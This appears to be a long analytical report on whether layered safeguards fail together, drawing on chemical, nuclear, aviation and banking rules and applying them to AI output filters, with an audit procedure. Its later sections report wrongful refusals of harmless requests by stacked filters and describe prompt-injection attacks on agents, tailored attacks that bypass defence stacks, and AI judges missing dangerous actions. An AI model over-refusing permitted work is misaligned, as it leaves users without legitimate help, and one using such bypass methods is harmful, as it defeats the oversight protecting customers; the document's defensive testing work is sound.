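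American hospitals can pay a private body such as the Joint Commission to accredit them, or a state agency can inspect them instead. Lam, Figueroa and Feyman (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, examined whether patients do better in accredited hospitals. Commins (2018), in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, reports that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, and that accredited hospitals did only slightly better on 30-day readmissions for 15 common conditions. According to Commins, the sample included 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed.

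Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, one of the study's co-authors, as saying that wealthy, big hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. That probably makes accreditation look better than it is, so the small difference is more striking. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the firms with the most controls are often the biggest targets. However, the study compares two kinds of outside inspection, so it can't show how hospitals would perform without any inspection.

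Pellegrini (2019) objected that studies should focus on the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve, and pointed to 170 published articles on accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four were negative. Counting studies has the same weakness as counting safeguards. If many of the 135 compare hospitals that chose accreditation with hospitals that didn't, they share a bias and are weaker evidence than 135 independent studies would be.

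*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none, and none found overall harm. Some studies found lower mortality in hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards than in those that complied poorly, but others found no such link. How well a hospital complies may therefore be more informative than whether it has a certificate.

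The choice of accreditor seems to make little difference. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its rival DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly. Even if the accreditors were equally good, 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴).

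Management system standards such as OHSAS 18001, which covered workplace safety, are a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) point out in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that such standards require only certain processes and procedures, so a certificate doesn't guarantee a good safety record.

Even so, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that 211 listed US manufacturers did better than expected on safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability after certification. The gains were larger at companies with complex operations, and at those where a problem in one part of the operation quickly affects the next.

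This is a good reason not to dismiss management systems as paperwork. But companies choose when to seek a certificate. A new chief executive who cares about safety might apply for one and replace dangerous machines in the same year, and the new machines could account for much of the improvement. Factories can also learn from injuries because everyone notices them, while a lender may never hear about the unlawful answers its filters missed.

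### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must do the audit, and employers must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, like those that New York State suggests to insurers, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

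*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for these audits at 391 employers in late 2023. The students and researchers found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two employers can use the same software but have different duties because one gives the software's scores more weight. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

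The published audits may overstate how fair the tools are. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below the 0.8 warning level, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found further problems, including missing data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If there were also 50 women who didn't state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them, the true ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once missing data are considered.

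They also note that applicants often pass through several tools and human decisions, so an audit of one tool is incomplete. Suppose two tools used in sequence each have an impact ratio of 0.85, with the second measured among the applicants who pass the first. Each ratio is above 0.8, but the combined ratio is 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85). Testing each tool separately would miss this low combined ratio, even if the tools' errors were uncorrelated.

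The number of violations recorded under New York City's AI hiring law depends heavily on who checks for them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

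The department has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, with AI among the priorities. Recorded violations could therefore rise even if employers comply better. Violation counts also would not show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because employers don't have to report what happened before the audits or what they changed afterwards.

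### Whether dependence explains the disappointing results

The Israeli and hospital security studies test whether the number of controls matters, while accreditation research tests whether having a certificate matters. The Israeli estimate for six basic measures suggests that some controls may matter more than others, but it can't separate the effect of those particular measures from the effect of how many there are. None of the studies tests whether controls reduce incidents less than expected because they fail together.

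The results don't establish that the measures are dependent. In the Israeli estimate, five additional measures lower the probability of an incident from 81% to 58%, so each one prevents about 6.5% of the incidents that would otherwise remain. Five good, independent measures should achieve far more. Dependence could explain the small effect, but so could weak measures or measures that address different attacks. Encryption, for example, doesn't stop an employee from clicking on a malicious link, even if it is fully independent of the malware detector.

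The laboratory tests of AI safeguards could measure dependence between safeguards because the researchers knew which ones missed each case. A comparable hospital study would need to record, for every breach, which tools should have stopped it, whether they were running, and which of them failed. It would also need to record the attacks that some tools missed and others caught, which never appear in a list of breaches.

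## How do other industries require independence to be shown?

Few industries can wait for enough accidents to learn which of their safeguards fail together. Engineers who design chemical plants, reactors and aircraft therefore decide in advance how much credit to give each safeguard, and they usually give none for independence until someone has justified it. Regulators have applied similar rules to the capital that banks and insurers must hold against losses.

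### Layers of protection in chemical plants

Many chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which has become more popular since a 2001 book on the method, according to AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers*. Analysts take one accident scenario at a time, such as a petrol tank that overflows and explodes. They estimate how often the initiating event occurs, multiply this by each protection layer's probability of failing, and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate.

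*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, allows credit for a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. An alarm by itself doesn't qualify, because someone still has to stop the flow. An independent layer shares no sensor, valve or operator with the initiating event or with another credited layer. To keep a layer auditable, the company must keep testing its performance, which the guidance describes as "far more than simply a management system audit".

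Suppose a tank keeps filling when it should have stopped 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The depot has an alarm that tells an operator to stop the pump, an automatic trip that closes a valve, and gas detectors with their own shut-off system. Each layer fails one time in ten. If all three are independent, the expected frequency of an explosion is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

If the alarm and the trip read the same level sensor, the analyst credits only one of them:

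0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

A company with a limit of 0.0001 now exceeds it by a factor of ten. A third alarm on the same sensor would earn no credit, so the company has a reason to buy a second sensor instead. SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance from Britain's environmental regulators, uses almost the same example. It notes that a single sensor is cheaper because the tank needs only one opening.

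The rule is deliberately crude. If the sensor causes half of each layer's failures, the alarm and the trip fail together about 5% of the time. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would give 1%, which is five times too low, while crediting only one layer gives 10%, which is twice too high. A company that wants more credit can analyze in more detail how each part might fail, but it has to defend the result.

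The British guidance treats people who check each other's work in a similar way. It distinguishes four levels of dependence between the checker and the person who did the task. At the worst level, there is no good reason to expect the checker to notice a mistake that the first person missed. The first person may also take less care because someone else will check. A company that can't justify claiming that checking reduces risk should not claim it. An AI developer could apply this directly to a language model that gives a "second opinion" on its own draft.

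Companies don't always follow the rule. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that operators of fuel depots had submitted to Britain's safety regulator. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers seemed to use the same level gauge or controller. One company listed the failure of its tank gauge as a possible cause of an overfill, then counted an alarm from the same gauge as a layer of protection. It claimed that its three layers failed 40%, 30% and 42% of the time, which multiplies to a 5% chance that all three fail. But a broken gauge can't be relied on to raise the alarm, and without that layer the chance that the other two fail is 17%.

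The reviewers could find this mistake because the method required the company to name its layers and the events they protect against. A list of safeguards alone would not have revealed it. The third test, auditability, seems to get less attention. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, companies often don't consider whether a layer can be audited until someone has to audit it.

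### The beta factor in electronic safety systems

A quick analysis can count two safeguards as either one layer or two, but designers of electronic safety systems often need to give partial credit for the second. The international standard IEC 61508 uses β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

Take two shut-off valves on a pipe, either of which can stop the flow. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) reproduces the standard's formula for two redundant channels. If we leave out repair times and the faults that the system detects by itself, it reduces to

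probability that both fail when needed ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Here λ is the rate at which a valve develops a dangerous hidden fault, and T is the time between tests. The second term covers common causes. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

The first term covers separate faults. At time t after a test, each valve has failed with a probability of about λt, so both have failed with a probability of about (λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)²/3. Squaring one valve's average failure probability, λT/2, gives (λT)²/4, which is a quarter too low. The difference arises because both valves are more likely to have failed late in the interval, even if their faults have no common cause. Similarly, two unrelated filters are both more likely to miss a subtle draft.

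In the Association's worked example, each valve develops 2.1 dangerous hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year. One valve fails 0.92% of the time when needed. Two would fail together 0.011% of the time if β were zero, but with β = 10% they fail together 0.10% of the time, about nine times as often. Common-cause failures account for more than 90% of the higher figure.

So everything depends on β, which designers usually estimate with a checklist. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes the one in IEC 61508, which has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology, staff training and protection from heat and damp. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

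This scoring looks like another way of counting safeguards. A company could earn points for training and procedures even if both its valves sit in the same corrosive seawater. Hauge and colleagues also find the score insensitive, since a company can separate its components better without changing β.

Engineers have a good reply, though. The checklist counts defences against shared failure, so adding a third identical valve doesn't improve the score. The lowest β it allows is 1%, so nobody can claim complete independence by answering every question well. Most importantly, experience can show that an estimated β is wrong.

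Hauge and colleagues did this for the Norwegian oil and gas industry by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance records from six installations. They recommended β values of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's earlier handbook. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5% to 12%. In the two-valve example, that change would roughly double the probability that both valves fail.

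Even with these records, they had to use judgement. Of 279 dangerous hidden faults in shutdown valves, 68 (24%) were part of a common-cause event. They consider this share too high an estimate of β because it includes valves that failed together but belonged to different safety functions. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment and others had very many, so an industry average may be a poor guide to any one site.

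The quality of the tests can matter more than β. In the Association's example of a complete safety system, raising β for some parts lowered the system's risk reduction factor from 777 to 717. Allowing for faults that the yearly tests don't reveal lowered it to 295.

### Digital protection in nuclear power

Unlike valves, which wear out, software fails because of design mistakes that every copy shares. Nuclear regulators have therefore had to consider a problem closer to the problem with AI filters.

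Under the single-failure criterion, a reactor's protection system must still work if any one component fails. Designers usually meet this requirement with redundant channels. The US rules count multiple failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure, but a designer can apply this only to occurrences somebody has thought of. Four channels that run the same program would survive a broken circuit board in one of them, but a hidden flaw in the program could disable all four during the same emergency.

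The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its policy on this in 1993. According to NRC slides, an applicant had to assess the "defense-in-depth and diversity" of the proposed system, then analyse each postulated common-mode failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. This meant assuming that the software had failed everywhere at once and working out what would happen if, for example, a pipe then broke. If the failure could disable a safety function, the policy required a different means of performing that function or an equivalent one, with documented reasons why the same flaw was unlikely to affect it. The applicant didn't have to estimate how likely the flaw was. According to the American Nuclear Society, an expert committee later judged the NRC's position correct but recommended that the agency keep revisiting its guidance.

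The NRC has since relaxed the policy. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to show that they have enough defence in depth. In some cases, this could mean having no diverse automatic system. The commissioners agreed, with edits, in a decision released in May 2023 (NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023)).

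The applicant still has to make the case, but it can now argue that a shared failure adds too little risk to justify a second system. That seems reasonable for a minor function, since a backup costs money and adds its own faults. But the argument needs a credible estimate of how often software fails everywhere at once, and nobody knows that number well. The older policy was more expensive but didn't require the estimate. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that existing analyses of common-cause failure in such systems mainly cover hardware. Knight and Leveson's experiment also showed that having separate teams write the programs doesn't remove shared mistakes.

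### Aircraft certification

Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to prove that failures are independent. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed new rules on safety assessments for airliners, it defined a single failure to include any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Two broken hydraulic lines therefore count as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that no single event would break both. This matters because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

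Manufacturers must also show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both systems, the rate is about once in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit.

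Manufacturers look for such causes with three kinds of analysis. *Common Cause Analysis of Circular Variable Nacelle Inlet Concepts for Aero Engines* (Kazula, Grasselt and Höschler, 2018) applies all three to a new engine design. Zonal safety analysis examines each area of the aircraft for parts that could damage their neighbours. Particular risk analysis considers events that can affect several systems at once, such as a bird strike or a fire. Common mode analysis looks for shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance.

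In *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014), engineers at Saab explain that they need to look beyond system schematics, which don't sufficiently cover how the hardware is physically installed, especially where space is tight. Two cables can be far apart on a diagram but run through the same duct. Similarly, a diagram of Lender A's chatbot could show its four filters as separate boxes without showing that they all call one model.

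### Diversification in bank and insurance capital

Banks hold capital against operational risk, which includes fraud, system failures and lawsuits. Under the Basel Committee's former advanced approach, a bank could use its own model to estimate the loss it would exceed in only one year in a thousand. A bank that estimates several types of loss this way has an incentive to assume that the worst losses won't all occur in the same year, because it could then hold less capital.

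Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank's separate estimates of operational risk "must be added" by default. A bank could use its own correlations only if it showed its supervisor that its method was sound and allowed for uncertainty, particularly in periods of stress. It also had to consider the effect of several large losses occurring at once.

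The permission was valuable. The Committee lists seven types of operational loss. If a bank estimates $100 million for each, adding them gives $700 million. If the losses followed a normal distribution, the total would be about $390 million with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, and about $265 million with no correlation. Real operational losses are extreme more often than a normal distribution implies, so these figures only illustrate how much the permission could be worth.

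With so much money involved, banks had good reason to produce evidence, but also to make it optimistic. They needed at least five years of internal loss records, which is too short a period to show whether once-in-a-thousand-years losses coincide. The Committee therefore also required external data and expert scenarios. It later replaced the whole approach with a standard formula, partly because banks' models differed so much that their results were hard to compare. Requiring firms to justify their correlations doesn't help much if supervisors can't tell a good justification from a bad one.

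European insurers can still earn credit for diversification. Article 121 of the Solvency II Directive, which EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards* reproduces, lets an insurer's internal model take account of dependencies within and across types of risk if supervisors are satisfied that the insurer measures diversification effects adequately. EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) adds that insurers must validate and document these models, justify any expert judgements and report to supervisors.

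### Applying the rule to AI

In all these industries, a company gets credit for independence only if it produces evidence. Without evidence, two alarms count as one, two broken lines count as a single failure, and a bank must add up its losses. The AI frameworks have no such default, so they don't penalize a lender that says nothing about how its filters fail together.

The methods themselves transfer less easily. In the table, I apply them to the two lenders, whose filters each miss 10% of unlawful drafts. For the third row, I give Lender A the worst β that the IEC 61508 checklist allows for sensors and valves, and Lender B the best.

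| Method | Joint miss rate, Lender A | Joint miss rate, Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the miss rates | 0.01% | 1% |
| Credit only one of any filters that share a component | 10% | 1% |
| Use β from the checklist's range (10% for A, 1% for B) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Rate in the original example | about 5% | about 1.4% |

The simple rule from chemical plants ranks the lenders correctly, although it underrates A and slightly overrates B. The range of β for hardware still puts A narrowly ahead, because even the highest value in that range is far too low for four prompts to one model. The two AI judges in Yang's main comparison, which both missed the same 5.2% of dangerous actions, correspond to a β of about 46%. An AI auditor could therefore use the idea of β, but not the engineers' values for it.

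Deciding what counts as a shared component is also harder with language models. Two alarms that use one sensor obviously share a component, but two language models from different companies may have no software in common and still have learned from much of the same text. A strict auditor might credit all language-model filters as one layer. That would undercount Yang's pairs of judges, which were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, though one is closer than two for most of that range.

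AI systems also change faster than valves do. Hauge and colleagues could learn from old maintenance records because the equipment stayed much the same, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind a filter overnight. The British guidance on fuel depots deals with a milder version of this problem. Minor software changes to a depot's ordinary control system may not be strictly reviewed. If that system doesn't meet the standard for safety systems, the company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it, even if past performance looks better. By analogy, if a filter missed 1% of drafts last year, the lender could claim a miss rate no lower than 10% unless it controlled and retested every update.

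AI developers can test their safeguards hundreds of times to see which ones fail, whereas chemical engineers can't overfill a tank that often. For accidental harms, a lender can often use a test like Yang's in place of the missing failure records, and repeat it after each update.

Attackers are a more fundamental problem because, unlike a stuck gauge, they search for the case that defeats every layer. LOPA multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that the layers fail, and attackers can change both. Suppose a customer finds a wording that gets past both of Lender B's filters and posts it online. Attempts with that wording could rise from one a year to thousands, and nearly all would succeed. Neither last year's frequency nor the 1.4% joint miss rate would then predict the harm, so credit based on ordinary conversations shouldn't count as evidence that B is protected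 against attack.

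## How can an auditor measure what a set of safeguards achieves together?

A lender can run its filters on thousands of drafts, so an auditor doesn't have to guess how much their failures overlap. The auditor can count the unlawful drafts that get past all of them. The following procedure combines methods from recent experiments on AI safeguards with sampling rules from medicine:

1. Define the harm and the unit of exposure.
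2. Map what the safeguards share.
3. Run the same labelled harmful cases through every safeguard.
4. Calculate single and joint miss rates, with their uncertainty.
5. Remove one safeguard at a time and count what newly gets through.
6. Have outside testers attack the complete system.
7. Measure wrongful refusals and delay.
8. Repeat the tests when a model changes.
9. Compare the results with incidents in use.

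### The harm and the unit of exposure

Lenders A and B both want to stop unlawful credit advice. The auditor first needs a definition of that advice clear enough that two lawyers would usually label the same draft the same way. The auditor should also define whether an answer counts as stopped when a filter refers it to a human, since that choice reversed several of Yang's conclusions.

Auditors also need to measure the miss rate as a share of unlawful drafts, rather than of all conversations. Lender A could truthfully report that only 0.05% of its 100,000 conversations a year end in unlawful advice, even though its filters let through 5% of unlawful drafts. The lower figure mostly reflects how seldom the chatbot drafts such advice.

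An auditor who cares about harm to individuals may prefer to count customers instead of drafts, because some customers encounter the hazard more than once. If a customer rephrases her question and the chatbot drafts unlawful advice three times, she has a 14% chance of receiving at least one unlawful answer from A (1 − 0.95³) and a 4% chance from B. These figures assume that a miss on one draft doesn't make a miss on the next more likely.

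### Shared dependencies

The auditor can then list what the filters have in common, mostly from contracts, configuration files and interviews. For the two lenders, the map might look like this:

| Dependency | Lender A's four filters | Lender B's two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All use one language model | Only one uses a language model |
| Supplier | One for all four | The lender wrote the rules; a supplier provides the model |
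| Training data | The same for all four | None for the rules |
| Prompt | Four prompts adapted from one template | One prompt |
| Reviewers | One employee reads all referred answers | One employee reads all referred answers |
| Threshold settings | One setting controls all four | Separate settings |
| Legal interpretation | One lawyer advised on all four | One lawyer advised on both |

Lender B's filters are technically different but share a lawyer. If she misread the law on promotional interest rates, she could have approved an unlawful text and told the language model to accept it too. At Lender A, a manager who relaxes the threshold after complaints about blocked answers weakens four filters at once.

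The auditor can't calculate a miss rate from the map but can use it to choose test cases. A's test should include hypothetical questions and any languages that its model handles poorly. B's test should include promotional rates, with labels from a different lawyer.

### The same cases through every filter

The auditor collects drafts labelled unlawful and runs every filter on each one. In normal use, a chatbot may stop checking once one filter has blocked a draft, so the auditor has to turn off this early stopping. The results fill a table with a row for each draft and a column for each filter. A joint miss is a row in which every filter let the draft through. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the cases with no safeguards, which exposes any safeguard that changes nothing.

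Drafts from real conversations are the best material, but finding them takes a lot of reading. If one conversation in 100 produces an unlawful draft, lawyers would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find 300. They could save time by reading more of the conversations that look risky, but they can't rely on the filters' warnings to pick them, because the drafts that every filter missed have no warning.

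If the lender writes its own test drafts or searches for particular types, it should weight each type by how often it occurs in actual use. In the earlier example, two filters had a joint miss rate of 5% when one draft in ten was subtle. Their joint miss rate would be 0.1% on a test set with no subtle drafts and 25% on one where half are subtle.

The cases also must not reveal the answer. Yang hid the human-written descriptions of the test actions from the AI judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a giveaway word. On one set of 87 dangerous actions, the DeepSeek judge missed seven without the descriptions and none when Yang showed them.

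### How many cases

Suppose that no draft gets past all the filters. If the true joint miss rate is J, the chance of this happening in n independent, representative cases is (1 − J)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of J that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the general formula for medical trials, which at this level of confidence becomes:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

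An auditor therefore needs about 300 harmful cases without a joint miss to show that the joint miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Harmless conversations don't count towards these totals. The same rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If 30 of the 300 drafts are in Polish and none gets through, the joint miss rate in Polish could still be about 10%.

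Ordinary error bars are unsuitable here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when a test records no failures, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which remain reliable in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

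In 300 cases, a joint miss rate of 1% produces about 3 joint misses and a rate of 5% produces about 15. Chance seldom blurs this difference, since the first rate gives more than seven misses only about 1% of the time, and the second gives seven or fewer about 2% of the time. The two lenders' typical results would be:

| Results on 300 unlawful drafts | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that each filter misses | About 30 | About 30 |
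| Drafts that all filters miss | 15 | 4 |
| Joint miss rate | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 3.1% to 8.1% | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| Result against a limit of 2% | Fails | Uncertain |
| Drafts newly let through without one filter | About 0 | About 26 |

Lender A clearly exceeds the 2% limit. Lender B's true rate of 1.4% is below the limit, but 300 drafts are too few to establish that. Even with 1,600 drafts, B would have only about an even chance of showing it with 95% confidence.

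The number of cases an auditor must test rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. According to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, if the true rate is 5%, it takes about 312 cases to show that it is below 7.5% and 5,711 to show that it is below 5.5%. A regulator that sets a limit of 2% should therefore expect lenders to aim well below it or pay for large tests.

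These numbers assume that each case adds new information. Suppose a lender makes 300 drafts by writing ten versions of each of 30 originals. If the results for versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the test provides as much information as about 55 independent drafts (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). With no joint misses, the upper limit on the joint miss rate would be about 5.5% instead of 1%.

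*ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on approving AI agents' actions quickly, reports that its system wrongly approved none of 1,360 test actions, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.28%. But many of the test actions came from closely related templates, and the paper says the figure is not an upper limit on the error rate in actual use.

### Limiting joint misses or proving independence

An auditor could instead demand proof that the filters fail independently. Yang couldn't establish this with 560 dangerous actions, even for pairs with no detectable link. The evidence comes mostly from joint misses, which are rare when filters are good. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is roughly

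√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a is the number of cases that both filters miss, b and c are the numbers that only one filter misses, and d is the number that both catch. If two independent filters each miss 10% of 560 cases, a is only about 6, so 1/a is by far the largest term.

These filters would need about 2,200 cases to have an 80% chance of meeting Yang's standard. Two independent filters that each miss 1% would need about 180,000. By contrast, better filters meet a limit on the joint miss rate more easily. The second pair lets through only 0.01% of harmful cases, so it would almost certainly have no joint misses in 300, which is enough to show a rate below 1%.

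The joint miss rate is also closer to what matters to customers than independence is, because even independent filters can miss too much. But a low joint miss rate doesn't show what would happen if one filter broke, so the auditor still needs the dependency map and the removal tests.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

If the filters only allow or block drafts, the auditor can simulate removing one by ignoring its column and recounting the joint misses. Removing any one of Lender A's four filters lets through almost no additional drafts, while removing either of Lender B's two filters lets through about 26 more of the 300.

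Removing two of Lender A's filters, however, would let through about one more draft, and removing three would let through about 15 more. The auditor should therefore also remove filters in groups, starting with those that share a dependency. Lender A could then reasonably keep two of its filters and spend the savings on a set of fixed rules.

Some safeguards rewrite text instead of blocking it. Removing one of these changes the text that the other safeguards receive, so the auditor has to run the whole system again without it.

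### Sixty-six combinations of defences

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, ran such tests on an AI agent that attackers tried to mislead through the material it read. From 13 defences, they assembled five stacks of four. They tested these stacks, every smaller combination they could make by leaving defences out, and the undefended agent, 66 versions in all. Each version attempted 40 ordinary tasks and faced 240 attacks. Averaging their results by the number of defences gives:

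| Defences | Versions tested | Successful attacks: average (range) | Ordinary tasks completed: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.3% | 80% |
| 1 | 13 | 8.2% (0.8–14.2%) | 72% (52.5–92.5%) |
| 2 | 27 | 4.2% (0–12.9%) | 58% (10–82.5%) |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0% (0–12.1%) | 43% (10–72.5%) |
| 4 | 5 | 1.9% (0–5.0%) | 29% (5–57.5%) |

On average, more defences stopped more attacks but also much more useful work. With four defences instead of none, successful attacks fell by 11 percentage points and completed tasks fell by 51 points. The averages cover different defences for each number of defences used, and only five versions had four, so other defences might not produce the same decline.

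The number of defences poorly predicted how any particular version performed. A single defence that checks each action the agent proposes allowed 0.8% of attacks and left 57.5% of tasks completed, both better than the average for stacks of four. A pair that marks outside content and restricts the agent's tools allowed 0.4% of attacks, with 77.5% of tasks completed. One stack of four stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of its 40 tasks. The attack results mean little without the task results, because an agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse.

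Adding a defence sometimes made the agent less secure. When Chen and colleagues added a text cleaner to the pair, successful attacks rose from 0.4% to 3.3%. The cleaner could remove the marks that the first defence had put around outside content. No attack succeeded against a repaired version that kept the marks. An extra filter can raise the joint miss rate only if it interferes with another safeguard, as the cleaner did here.

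### Outside testers

Chen and colleagues first used the same attacks on all 66 versions. They then tailored attacks to three complete stacks, including the pair and the stack of four that had stopped every earlier attack. The pair and the stack of four each let through 8 of 100 tailored attacks, so the larger stack no longer had a security advantage to offset the work it prevented.

An auditor should therefore give outside testers the complete chatbot, a description of its filters and enough time to look for weaknesses. At Lender A, the testers need a wording that misleads one language model, while at Lender B they need an unlawful answer that also satisfies the fixed rules.

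To measure what safeguards achieve together, an auditor needs to attack the complete system, and attacking each filter separately is not a substitute. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete systems, each pair let through at least as much as its stronger safeguard did alone.

The testers should report how many attempts they made and how long they spent, because finding nothing in an afternoon is weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because their attempts aren't a random sample. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates developers' safeguards, has published guidance for such work, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan.

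### Wrongful refusals and delay

The auditor also runs harmless conversations through the complete chatbot. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, A's four filters together block between 2% and 8%, and B's two block between 2% and 4%. Overlap helps customers here, because the total is lower when filters block the same conversations. A's four filters share a model, so they could wrongly block fewer conversations than four unrelated filters would.

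This calculation fails when safeguards interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. It refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second collection, so the result also depends on which harmless requests are tested.

Chen and colleagues' four-defence stack failed to complete 38 tasks, and they traced 30 of those failures to interactions between the defences. In a separate test, one defence added characters to a file's number, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. An auditor can only find such problems by running the safeguards together.

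Delay is easier to measure but can also be misleading. One pair of defences stopped every attack but took an average of 935 seconds per task, compared with 15 for the undefended agent. The four-defence stack took only 11 seconds, probably because it failed early in many tasks. The auditor should therefore report delay separately for tasks that end in a useful answer.

### Model changes and incidents

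A lender may not notice when a supplier changes the model behind a filter. Yang requested one version of a Claude model for 112 batches of test cases, but a different version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign was the field that records which model replied. A lender should log that field for every answer and repeat the test when its value changes.

A newer model isn't necessarily a better filter. One Claude judge missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, while its predecessor missed only 21 but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for the newer model. The test conditions differed slightly. Results also depend on the model being protected. The agent protected by Chen and colleagues' four-defence stack completed 5% of its tasks with one model and about half with two others.

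Darapaneni and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of tests on a schedule to detect such changes. The auditor should also add cases the lender hasn't seen, since a lender that keeps adjusting its filters to the same 300 drafts will eventually pass even if it is no safer.

The last step is to compare the test results with what happens in use. For Lender A, the tests predict about 50 unlawful answers a year. Complaints won't confirm this number, because many customers won't know that the advice was unlawful. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

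Lawyers could read a random sample of answers instead. If they read 3,000 conversations and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 100 unlawful answers a year, so the sample couldn't distinguish A from B. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thorough the search was whenever someone reports no harm. Incidents are more useful for finding what the test left out. If several involve a type of draft that was missing from the 300, the auditor should add it and measure the joint miss rate again.

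### Where testing falls short

A test set can fail to resemble real use in ways that nobody notices. If the lender doesn't know how common each type of draft is, it can report a joint miss rate for each type and use the highest as a cautious estimate. A second test set, written by people who haven't seen the first, gives some idea of how much the result depends on who wrote the test.

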